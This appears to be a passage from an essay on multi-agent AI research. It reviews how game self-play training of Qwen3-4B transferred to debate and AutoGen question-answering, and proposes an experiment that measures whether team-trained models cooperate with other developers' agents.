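Practice in games is useful only if the skills carry over to other work. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B through self-play in tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, and a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which the players share one score. They then put the model, without further training, into two existing multi-agent systems that answer questions in mathematics and other subjects. The agents debate in one system and collaborate in the other, AutoGen.

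| Game training | Alone | Debate | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 72.5% | 79.1% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.5% | 75.0% | 80.2% |
| Poker | 61.4% | 74.5% | 81.5% |
| Hanabi | 62.1% | 73.7% | 81.5% |
| All three games | 62.8% | 76.0% | 82.2% |

Averaged over seven benchmarks, training on all three games raised the score by 3.5 points in debate and 3.0 in AutoGen, but it also raised the score of the model working alone by about 2. So perhaps 1 to 1.5 points came from better teamwork and the rest from better general reasoning. The largest gain in either multi-agent system was 10 points, in AutoGen on the mathematics test AIME, which amounts to three more correct answers out of 30.

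An analysis of failures gives some further evidence of better teamwork. On a set of hard science questions, fewer debate failures were caused by an agent ignoring another's input or drifting from the task. Yuan and colleagues also argue that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games for collaboration. The evidence for this is mixed, since the poker player did exactly as well as the Hanabi player in AutoGen.

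The choice of opponent had a clearer effect. A model trained at poker only against a fixed expert scored zero in all the other games, while one trained against itself did reasonably well in them. A model trained at tic-tac-toe against a fixed opponent was better at that game but worse at Connect Four and Hanabi. A purchasing agent that practised against one scripted supplier might fail just as badly with others.

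None of the training games mixed shared and conflicting interests. In tic-tac-toe and poker, one player's gain is the other's loss, and in Hanabi the players win or lose together. Although the debaters argued against each other, they were all trying to get the right answer for one user. *MARSHAL* is therefore modest evidence that skills from games can improve teamwork, but it doesn't show how teamwork affects dealings with agents that serve someone else.

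### A direct test of transfer

Researchers could measure that effect by training three versions of one base model with equal computation. The first would work in teams for a shared reward, the second would do similar tasks alone as a control, and the third would play mixed-motive games. They would train the third with a method such as Advantage Alignment, because ordinary training would probably make it selfish. Each version would need several independent training runs, since results can differ so much between runs.

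All three versions would then play with models from other developers, in games that none of them had practised. In each game, a player's score would be its own payoff plus α times the other player's payoff. At α = 1 both players have the same score, at α = 0 each player's score is just its own payoff, and at α = −1 one player's gain is the other's loss. The researchers would lower α in small steps and record when each version stopped cooperating.

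That point reveals how much a model cares about the stranger's score. With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs, an agent that gives the stranger's score a weight of w should stop cooperating with a cooperator when α falls below (2 − 3w) / (3 − 2w):

| Weight on the stranger's score (w) | Stops cooperating when α falls below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | never, until α reaches −1 |

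If the team-trained version stopped cooperating at the same value of α as the version trained alone, team training would not have made it more willing to help strangers. The training might still have taught it useful skills, which would raise joint scores near α = 1. If the team-trained version kept cooperating at much lower values of α, its helpfulness would have carried over from teammates to strangers, and its own score would show how much its principal lost as a result.

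Some strangers should defect, so that the researchers can distinguish models that reciprocate from models that cooperate unconditionally. In half the games, the researchers could also tell the model that the stranger works for the same principal, while keeping the payoffs the same. A model that cooperated more in those games would be responding to the label rather than the incentives.

In longer games, the models could make promises, and later partners would see whether they had kept them. The researchers should also train a new selfish opponent against each finished version, as Piche and colleagues did, because a model may do well against unfamiliar opponents but lose to one that has had time to learn its weaknesses.
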